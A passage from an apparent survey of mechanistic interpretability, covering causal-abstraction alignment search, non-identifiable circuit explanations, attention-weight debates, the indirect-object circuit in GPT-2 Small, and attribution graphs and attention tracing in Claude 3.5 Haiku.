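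3. The pair contains everything we need to run the algorithm, because input 3 supplies the value of $a = b$ and input 8 supplies the rest. If these inputs are the source and base from the earlier example, the algorithm predicts "true".
4. Pick some activations from which the rest of the network answers "true", and have $\phi^{-1}$ turn (3, 8) into them.

We can do the same for every other pair. A small enough change to the activations leaves the answer the same, so uncountably many activations lead to each answer. Since the pairs can be listed one by one, there are enough activations to give each pair its own, which keeps the map reversible. For deeper networks, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

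In step 4 we write the algorithm's predictions into the map. The argument works whether or not the network compares $a$ with $b$. The only reason the network has to be right about unaltered inputs is that a swap between two identical inputs leaves it with its usual output.

If we place no limits on the map, a perfect alignment shows little more than that the network computes the right function and is big enough. Two networks that reach the same outputs in different ways would get the same result, as with an abductive explanation. Sutter and colleagues conclude that unrestricted causal abstraction is vacuous as a way of understanding a network.

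### Aligning networks that have learned nothing

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but such a map might be too complicated to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks. Their network for the hierarchical equality task had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99% accurate. They compared three kinds of alignment: direct matches to neurons, linear maps (orthogonal matrices), and non-linear maps (reversible neural networks).

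For the algorithm with two separate comparisons, non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate at all three layers. Linear maps were much less accurate at the third layer than at earlier ones, which on its own might suggest that the network has merged the comparisons by then. With the most complex map, accuracy was above 80% even for a network whose weights were still random.

Training failed to produce an accurate alignment for one algorithm, which copies $a$ as its only intermediate step and does all the comparing at the end. Accuracy stayed around 50% for every kind of map. When the team trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% accuracy on those examples, which suggests that the map could memorise a short list but lacked the capacity for the full task.

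The second task, *indirect object identification*, is to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. The team tested language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task.

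Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training, although the model only began to answer correctly after about 3,000 steps. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network already solves the task. Such alignment is possible because nearly every swap creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, and the map can turn that combination into activations that lead to the right name.

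Another experiment comes closest to a test with a known answer. The team used six vectors to make three comparisons, $P$, $Q$ and $R$. The output can be written as $(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R)$ or as $Q \wedge (P \vee R)$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The two formulas always give the same result, but their intermediate steps differ. The team trained one network so that half of its second layer held $P \wedge Q$ and the other half held $Q \wedge R$. They trained another so that one half held $Q$ and the other held $P \vee R$. They then tried to align each network with both algorithms at that layer.

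| Algorithm built into the network | Map | Accuracy for that algorithm | Accuracy for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R)$ | linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| $Q \wedge (P \vee R)$ | linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| Either | non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, but non-linear maps couldn't distinguish the two. Simple memorisation doesn't explain this, because the maps had to succeed on inputs they hadn't been trained on. A powerful map can apparently learn to do part of the task itself. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, because a sufficiently complex probe can compute a concept that the network never uses.

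### Is there a good reason to prefer linear maps?

Interventions can therefore show what a network's parts mean only if we restrict the map. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but once we allow more complex maps, we have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

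One argument for linear maps is that they find variables the rest of the network can easily use. Each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can directly use a variable stored along a direction, but probably not one that takes a ten-layer network to extract. Geiger and colleagues mention the same heuristic in neuroscience, where researchers often look for linear relations between brain activity and the features of a model. The argument gives a reason to expect linear storage, though later layers could decode some variables that aren't stored linearly.

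Evidence on whether networks represent variables linearly is mixed. Researchers have found linear encodings of many variables in language models, including sentiment and recalled facts, but they generally assumed linearity in their search, so they could hardly have found non-linear ones. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols do have clear non-linear representations. They store each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes which symbol it is and whose size encodes its position. If a symbol occurs twice, both copies lie on the same line, so no rotation can separate them.

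The Pythia experiments give some support to linear maps. For the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map was almost perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. They also note that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there are independent reasons to think the variables in question are stored linearly.

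### Competing explanations of one small network

Even a strict limit on the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability determine a unique explanation. They borrowed a term from statistics, where a model is *identifiable* if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively and matched variables directly to neurons, without a learned map.

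Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The team looked for explanations using the field's two main strategies.

The first strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. The team ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent sets of labels, which gave about 45,500 explanations in total.

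One neuron can have several labels. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 1.1 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count every value above 0.2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only values above 0.8. Both labels fit the neuron perfectly, and either is acceptable as long as we can label the later neurons to match.

The second strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The team tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They could have tried many more, since XOR can be written in 56 ways using formulas up to three gates deep.

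When the team enlarged each hidden layer from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The counts for the first strategy are underestimates, because the team considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm.

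These totals overstate the disagreement. The 85 circuits didn't have to be minimal, so some may be others with extra neurons. The team also counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but if a network stores a value twice, both locations are real. Cases are harder when one neuron fits both "and" and "or", or when two different algorithms fit equally well, because the tests then can't determine what the network computes in its intermediate steps.

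A network this small may also be unusually ambiguous, since it has only four combinations of inputs to get right. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But the ambiguity remained in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The team searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

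Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that needing one more neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, for instance, can describe a mechanical system by Lagrange's or Hamilton's method, which seem to rest on different underlying quantities but give identical predictions.

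### Running an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before neural networks were common. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only requires some mapping from an object's states to the program's states, far too many objects run far too many programs. David Chalmers replied that the object must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program. Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because causal abstraction already includes Chalmers's requirement.

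They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some reversible map aligns with it, relative to that class of maps. One of their examples, a circuit for hierarchical equality, shows how strange this can be. The circuit has two internal variables, $D_1$ and $D_2$. $D_1$ records whether $a = b$, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. The circuit computes $D_2$, the final answer, from all four inputs in one step and copies it to the output.

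This circuit never computes $c = d$ separately, but we can define new variables, $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = (D_1 = D_2)$, so that $B_2$ always has the truth value of $c = d$. For our base, $D_1$ is true and $D_2$ is false, so $B_1$ is true and $B_2$ is false. We set $B_1$ to its value from the source, which is false, and translate back. $D_1$ is now false, and since $B_2$ is still false, $D_2$ must differ from $D_1$ and is therefore true. The output is true, as the algorithm with two comparisons predicts, but only because the translation changed $D_2$. The translation isn't linear, so a rule that allows only linear maps would exclude it.

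Geiger and colleagues argue that such an alignment still provides perfect control of the system, at least in principle. They think it would be hard to ask for more if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time. This seems to overrate the map in the theorem. To use the map, we would need a list of what the algorithm predicts for every possible swap, and the explanation would then come from the list. The list would also fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation be compact.

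Geiger and colleagues say that a true claim about implementation may explain very little. We usually want to know how a system will behave in cases we haven't seen. Suppose a child can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces, and can also tell up from down. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to do equally well when we replace the faces with arrows. This prediction is justified only if the child can feed arrows into the same internal variable that handled faces. A variable that exists only through a contrived mapping gives us no reason to expect that the child can do this.

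This gives a reason for restricting maps that doesn't depend on linearity, and Sutter and colleagues' data illustrate it. In their main experiments on indirect objects, the same names could appear in training and test sentences. When they tested with only new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-weight model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The new names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which the original test sentences had not done. Geiger and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' difficulty in training a map as further evidence that contrived maps are hard to learn, but that difficulty was mainly with the algorithm that copies $a$, and the team learned nearly perfect maps for several other algorithms.

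Testing on new kinds of input may still leave more than one algorithm consistent with the results. The experiment with two equivalent formulas used new examples of the same kind, so it doesn't show whether a harder test would have ruled out the wrong formula.

To represent something, a variable must do more than play a causal role. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three criteria for representation from the philosopher Harding. A variable such as $c = d$ in a well-aligned network can meet the first two, that it carries information and that the network uses this information, because of its place in the algorithm. The third, that it can misrepresent something, is harder to meet.

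Suppose a network does the task correctly except that it treats 6 and 9 as equal. An algorithm that checks whether two numbers are "equal, or a 6 and a 9" fits this network better than one that checks only whether they are equal. According to the better-fitting algorithm, the network makes no internal mistake. To say that it misrepresents 6 and 9 as the same number, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm might predict more, or that the larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it. In either case, the swaps alone don't determine what the variable represents.

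In response to the theorem, the 2026 paper *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* recommends simplifying the network's own diagram first and then reading candidate algorithms off the simpler parts. Researchers could then test these candidates with interventions. Alignment search, by contrast, starts with a proposed algorithm and then looks for a map. The paper's approach should leave fewer contrived candidates, because an alignment that needs a very complicated map would have a long description. More than one candidate may still remain, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity and simplicity could not single out an explanation even in networks with a handful of neurons.

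## What has to be added before tracing through attention heads is informative?

Alignment search looks in a network for a proposed algorithm, whereas a trace starts from what the network computed on one input. Tull and colleagues objected that tracing an input through a transformer's attention heads can't yield a rewrite explanation while the heads have no interpretation. Researchers who trace language models have found that a trace lacks labels for the heads and several other things as well.

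### What a trace records about a head

For each head, a trace contains a table of attention weights and the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at each position. Elhage and colleagues use the combined maps $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ to write the attention $A_{ij}$ that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the vector $h_i$ that the head adds at position $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\big), \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

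Researchers call $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ the head's *QK circuit*, which determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ its *OV circuit*, which determines what it copies.

Suppose that at the last word of "the film was not good", a head gives 0.9 of its attention to "the" and 0.1 to "not". Suppose also that the OV circuit turns "the" into the vector (0.02, 0.01) and "not" into (3, −2). The head then adds

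$$0.9 \times (0.02,\ 0.01) + 0.1 \times (3,\ -2) = (0.018,\ 0.009) + (0.3,\ -0.2).$$

Nearly all of this comes from "not". Someone who looked only at the attention weights would conclude that the head was mostly reading "the".

In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, we can read a head's two circuits without labelling the head. The head's inputs are token embeddings and its output goes straight to the output scores, so we can multiply the embedding and output matrices into the two circuits. The QK circuit becomes a table with a score for every pair of tokens, and the OV circuit becomes a table of how each token, if attended to, changes the score of every possible next token.

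Elhage and colleagues used these tables to explain a mistake. In their models, a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the OV circuit's output depends only on the word "keep". It raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", and the QK circuit can only adjust how much it raises them. This explains a regularity in the model's behaviour from its weights, using tables in which every row and column stands for a word.

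With 50,000 tokens, though, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of such a model to understanding a large database, where nothing about the algorithm is unknown but there is too much data for anyone to hold in their head.

This approach fails in deeper models because later heads read a stream that also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. Those outputs aren't words, so they can't be used to label the rows and columns of the table.

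### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers argued about attention weights well before they could trace whole transformers. Many text classifiers of the 2010s were recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism, and people often showed users its weights to explain which words mattered.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that "Attention is not Explanation". According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), they found that attention weights often didn't correlate with measures of how sensitive the output was to each word, and that a completely different set of weights could often produce the same prediction. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero and found that the prediction often stayed the same.

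Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by explanation. They agreed that attention sometimes contributes little, because on some datasets a model with equal weights for all words did about as well as the original. But they also put a model's learned attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately. This network did better than one trained without them, so the weights contained information about which words matter. The alternative weights that produced the same predictions did poorly on this test.

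*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either position. The formulas above help explain part of the disagreement. An attention weight exactly records one step of the computation, so it is faithful in the same sense as any other part of a trace. But it doesn't measure importance, which also depends on the OV circuit and on what later layers do with the result.

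### Giving whole heads a job

One way to make a trace more informative is to work out what each head does. The best-known attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The team assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 heads. The main steps are as follows:

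1. Several heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. *S-inhibition heads* carry this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John" (S stands for subject).
3. *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

There are also *negative name movers*, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup heads, which take over if someone removes the name movers.

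To test this circuit, the team replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages over similar sentences. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's lead for "Mary" over "John". This explanation is much better than a list of attention weights, and it mostly uses functional roles of the kind Kästner and Crook describe.

The 87% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the experiment's design as well as on the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller and colleagues found that scores like this are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices, such as what replaces the removed parts.

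Part of the explanation also turned out to be wrong. Some of the researchers later used sparse autoencoders to break the heads' outputs into features, and found that the model tracked whether a name came before or after "and", rather than the name's position as they had thought. They had been roughly right about the heads' roles, but knowing a head's role didn't reveal what information it passed on.

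*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) revisits the same circuit and splits the heads' weights into smaller components. In one negative name mover, the attention from "to" to "Mary" came mostly from query components labelled "prepositions, verbs" and a key component labelled "names". Removing these components shifted the head's attention, which confirmed their role. Some other components have no clear meaning yet, and the analysis did not cover sentences with three different names.

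### Adding features and straight lines between them

A head can do unrelated things on different texts, so Anthropic's researchers built traces out of features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes *attribution graphs*, which show how features active on one prompt lead to one output token. The researchers build each graph in four stages.

**Replace the MLPs.** The team trains a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

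$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to 0. Replacing the original model's MLPs with these features gives the *replacement model*.

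The replacement model makes errors, so the team runs the original model on one prompt and adds back whatever the features missed at each layer and position. The team also freezes the attention weights and the residual stream's normalisation factors at their values from that run. The result matches the original model's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt.

**Calculate the connections.** The only non-linear step left is the threshold inside each feature. Up to that threshold, a feature's input is a plain sum, and each active feature $s$ contributes

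$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to a later feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from one to the other, including those through frozen attention heads.

A short prompt can have millions of connections, so the team prunes them, keeping those with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

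Linear connections are important because each term's contribution to a sum is well defined. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from "Texas", 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from "say a capital", and −0.4 from an error term. Its input is 2.8, and we know exactly how much came from each source. If the input were instead a product, such as 2 × 3 = 6, setting either factor to 0 would reduce it to 0, so we couldn't say how much of the 6 came from each.

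Those labels come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

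A neuron-level record of the same run would have contained the same arithmetic, but nobody could have identified the concept of Texas in it.

### Why did the head attend there?

Because the attention weights are frozen and taken as given, the graph shows what a head carried from one position to another but not why it attended to the source position, which is sometimes the only interesting part.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It shows that the model produced "Sally" because the word was in the text, but not why it produced that word rather than any other. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless". Another such prompt is a multiple-choice question about the end of the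 Second World War, where the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap by dividing up the attention scores. If we write the stream at the query position as a sum of features $f_i$ with activations $z_i$, and the stream at the key position as a sum of features $g_j$ with activations $u_j$, the score becomes

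$$x_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, u_j\, \big(f_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_j\big) + \text{terms with biases or errors}.$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion and points out that the bracketed part depends only on the weights. We can therefore calculate how strongly a head would match two features without running the model on any text.

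One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts ends with a second mention of "Aunt Mary Sue", cut off after "Mary", and the model correctly adds "Sue". The example below shows the calculation for a head that attends from the last "Mary" back to "Sue". Its labels follow the team's findings, but the numbers are invented. The activations are in brackets, and the third number in each product is the match between the two features.

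| | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Key: token after "Mary" (3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: name of an aunt or uncle (2)** | 2 × 1 × 1.2 = 2.4 | 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 |
| **Query: "Mary" (1)** | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 |

The four terms add up to 5.7. If biases and errors add 0.3, the score for "Sue" is 6. The head apparently combines two rules, one for attending to relatives' names and one for attending to whatever followed "Mary" last time. In the real model, too, only the two matching pairs contributed strongly.

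Softmax turns the score into an attention weight by comparing it with the scores of other tokens. If only one other token has a score high enough to matter, and that score is 4, "Sue" gets $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 88% of the attention. Without the "token after 'Mary'" feature, the score for "Sue" would drop to 2.7 and its share to 21%. But if the other token's score were 8, "Sue" would get only 12% even with all its features intact. A full explanation of why the head attended to "Sue" therefore has to cover the other tokens' scores too. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores by hand, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

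The number of pairs is another difficulty. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms. The score is manageable when a few terms dominate. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to summarise heads with rules that name a query feature and a key feature, and finds that such rules don't suit heads whose behaviour depends on a balance between many positive and negative terms.

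### Which head carried the information?

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if we know that the head mattered. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate each head's share of a connection between two features, which they call its *head loading*. For a source feature with direction $v_s$ and activation $a_s$ and a target feature with direction $v_t$ and activation $a_t$, it is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} W_O W_V\, v_s\big)\, A_{ts},$$

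where $A_{ts}$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to a token has a loading near zero if its OV circuit turns the source feature into almost nothing, or into something unrelated to the target.

This is hard to calculate in the original graphs because a connection may span many layers and pass through a different head in each. With 12 heads per layer, information crossing ten layers can, at each layer, either go through one of the 12 heads or bypass attention, which gives $13^{10}$ routes, or about 138 billion. To avoid this, the team switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so each connection spans only one layer.

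The switch let the team explain where heads attend, but connections through MLPs were no longer linear. The method therefore lost some of the linearity that had made the earlier contributions well defined.

The new method resolved several of the open questions. In the multiple-choice example, the important heads matched a "correct answer" feature on the key side with a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. They were also biased towards correct answers whatever the query.

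When the model is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", one set of attention heads, the *concordance heads*, attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together. Another set, the *discordance heads*, does so if they clash. "Yellow" and "banana" raise the attention scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. This was the most surprising result, because the researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow". They found no clear evidence that it did. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

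The features at "banana" were much the same in both cases, but the heads that carried them differed. A graph that added all the heads together would not have shown this.

### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the researchers changed labelled features instead of the variables of a proposed algorithm.

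Kamath and colleagues ran similar tests on attention. When they removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally" only from the input that certain heads used to compute their keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical aunts' names. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to do this, perhaps because other heads compensate when one stops attending. In the banana example, replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of the concordance and discordance heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

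These tests confirm the direction of an effect more often than its exact result. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features works out the last digit from "6" and "9", while others estimate the approximate total. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

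Some of the agreement is also automatic, because Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, which forces some of the effects within that range to match the graph. They also freeze the attention weights, so their experiments can't show any effect a feature has by redirecting attention. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's final output the best evidence, because neither problem affects those changes.

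Across many pairs of features, the graphs' predictions of how strongly the first feature influences the second had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first, so the graphs usually ranked stronger effects above weaker ones. When the team changed the substitute and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

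### How much do the graphs leave out?

Before the errors are added back, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicts the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The test used prompts that the original got right without being very confident. Adding the errors back makes the match exact, but the added terms have no labels, and nothing in the graph explains where they came from.

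In one example graph, nodes that were or could be labelled supplied 80% of the inputs to other nodes, weighted by importance. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, because a single error term anywhere along a path makes the path untraceable. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software that a user had disguised with jumbled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes at the jumbled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

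The labels are imperfect too. Addition is simple enough that the researchers could check every feature on all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on sample texts. For example, they had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect labels for vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal, to be worse.

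Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They made that estimate before the work on attention scores, which should have raised the proportion, but Kamath and colleagues don't give a new figure. In their multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues still couldn't determine how the "correct answer" feature arises, because error terms hid its inputs from other tokens.

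### Tracing attention in 2026

Much of the more recent work looks at what a head does across many texts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for this and use it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked again at a head that earlier work had found to measure the width of a line of text, and saw that it also connects the two halves of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

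Explaining single examples isn't enough. Dividing up the attention score for the year 1776 suggests that the head matches a "1" with any three-digit ending. But when every year from 1000 to 1999 was tested, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that none of the individual explanations had indicated.

Another head tends to attend between things that don't belong together. The team wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of them was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

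In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The words alone don't explain this, but an earlier head had copied Zambian features from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a", and the later head matched these with the Ivory Coast feature. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, which supports this explanation. But with other African countries the median attention was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries accounts for only part of the original 0.87.

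Luger and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to break attention layers into simple, meaningful units that still reproduce most of the computation, as transcoders do for MLPs. Several existing methods divide up what heads write, but one unit may be spread over several heads, and some units may need too many dimensions to be described by a few pairs of features. The tool also examines one query and one key at a time, so it would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B", which a head can carry out by giving A a higher score.

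Other researchers are looking for better units. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the shared query-key space into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts and attributes attention scores to them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights into components and treats each attention score as a sum over pairs of them. We can then add up selected pairs to see what attention they would produce across a whole prompt.

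### Do these methods meet the objection?

Tull and colleagues write that assigning rich interpretations to a network after training would arguably solve the main problems of explainable AI, but would take a great deal of work. So far they have been right about the work, since even a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and people still label and group the features largely by hand.

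Attribution graphs answer the part of the objection about missing labels, but only on some prompts and for some of the values involved. The connection from "Texas" to "say Austin", for example, is a labelled step in the computation, and breaking down attention scores explains in readable terms why some heads attend where they do. But as with sparse autoencoders, an exact derivation has to include the unlabelled error terms, and on the malicious-software prompt these are almost everything.

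The interventions fit better into Tull and colleagues' category of diagram surgery, which requires labels only for the part being replaced and its replacement. Swapping "Texas" for "California" counts as diagram surgery to the extent that those two labels are right.

None of this would settle the loan example. A graph showing why "employed homeowner" leads to "reliable" uses attention weights frozen from the run on that phrase, so we couldn't reuse it in a proof about the longer text that also includes a question about a loan.

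To cover many prompts at once, Ameisen and colleagues also studied connections that depend only on the weights. Most of these connections made sense for the features involved in adding two-digit numbers. For example, the feature for "6 + 9" promotes answers ending in 5. Among all the features of a model, however, many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together, so they don't affect what the model does. The team could filter these out using records of which features are active on the same texts, but this also hides connections through which one feature prevents another from becoming active. The basic version of the analysis also ignores everything that passes through an attention head.

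## Can a model be rewritten or trained so that its parts are easier to interpret?

Attribution graphs describe a substitute for a model, and their unlabelled error terms cover whatever the substitute gets wrong. We can instead change the model itself, either by rewriting a trained model in simpler parts that compute the same function or by training a new model under rules that keep its parts simple.

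### Rewriting a layer

Suppose a layer multiplies a vector of 100 numbers by a 100 by 100 matrix $W$, which has 10,000 entries. If $W$ has rank 2, every row is a mixture of the same two rows, and we can write

$$W = BA,$$

where $A$ is a 2 by 100 matrix and $B$ is 100 by 2. The layer now reduces its input to two numbers and calculates all 100 outputs from them. It computes exactly the same function, but we need only 400 numbers to describe it, and someone who wants to interpret it can start with the two intermediate values.

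In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues call this kind of step compressive refinement. It breaks a model's boxes into simpler ones without changing the function it computes, and it shortens the whole description, which they measure in bits. With a code that uses 8 bits for each number and 16 for each box or wire, the original layer takes 80,048 bits (one box, two wires and 10,000 numbers) and the rewritten layer takes 3,280 (two boxes, three wires and 400 numbers).

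Their own example is a linear classifier that turns 64 inputs into two scores for animals and two for colours. As a single box it takes 2,096 bits. A diagram in which both decisions use a shared intermediate box takes 1,824. Cutting the colour decision's connection to that box reduces the total to 1,744 and separates the two decisions. Every extra box or wire adds bits, so at some point dividing a model more finely stops reducing the total.

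The framework by Gauderis and colleagues also requires a label based on a box's place in the diagram to agree with one based on the function the box computes. If we looked only at behaviour, we could describe what a model does but not how, and a label based only on structure might have nothing to do with what its box computes.

Taken strictly, this rule also excludes some harmless labels. In the slippery-ground model, we labelled one wire "rain" and another "wetness", and each can carry any real number. If a label depends only on the mathematical object it is attached to, both wires must get the same label, unless we treat the two sets of numbers as different objects. The rule therefore works better for labels like "adds its inputs" than for labels that connect the model to the world.

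### Is a shorter model easier to understand?

Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into two parts. *Representation complexity*, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the number of bits needed to write down the wiring and the function of each box. *Interpretation complexity*, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the number needed to put those functions into human terms. If we rewrite a model $M$ as $M'$, the total gets no longer as long as

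$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \;\geq\; L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M).$$

Under the *parsimony criterion*, the explanation is worse if the new version saves 500 bits of description but its boxes take 700 more bits to interpret.

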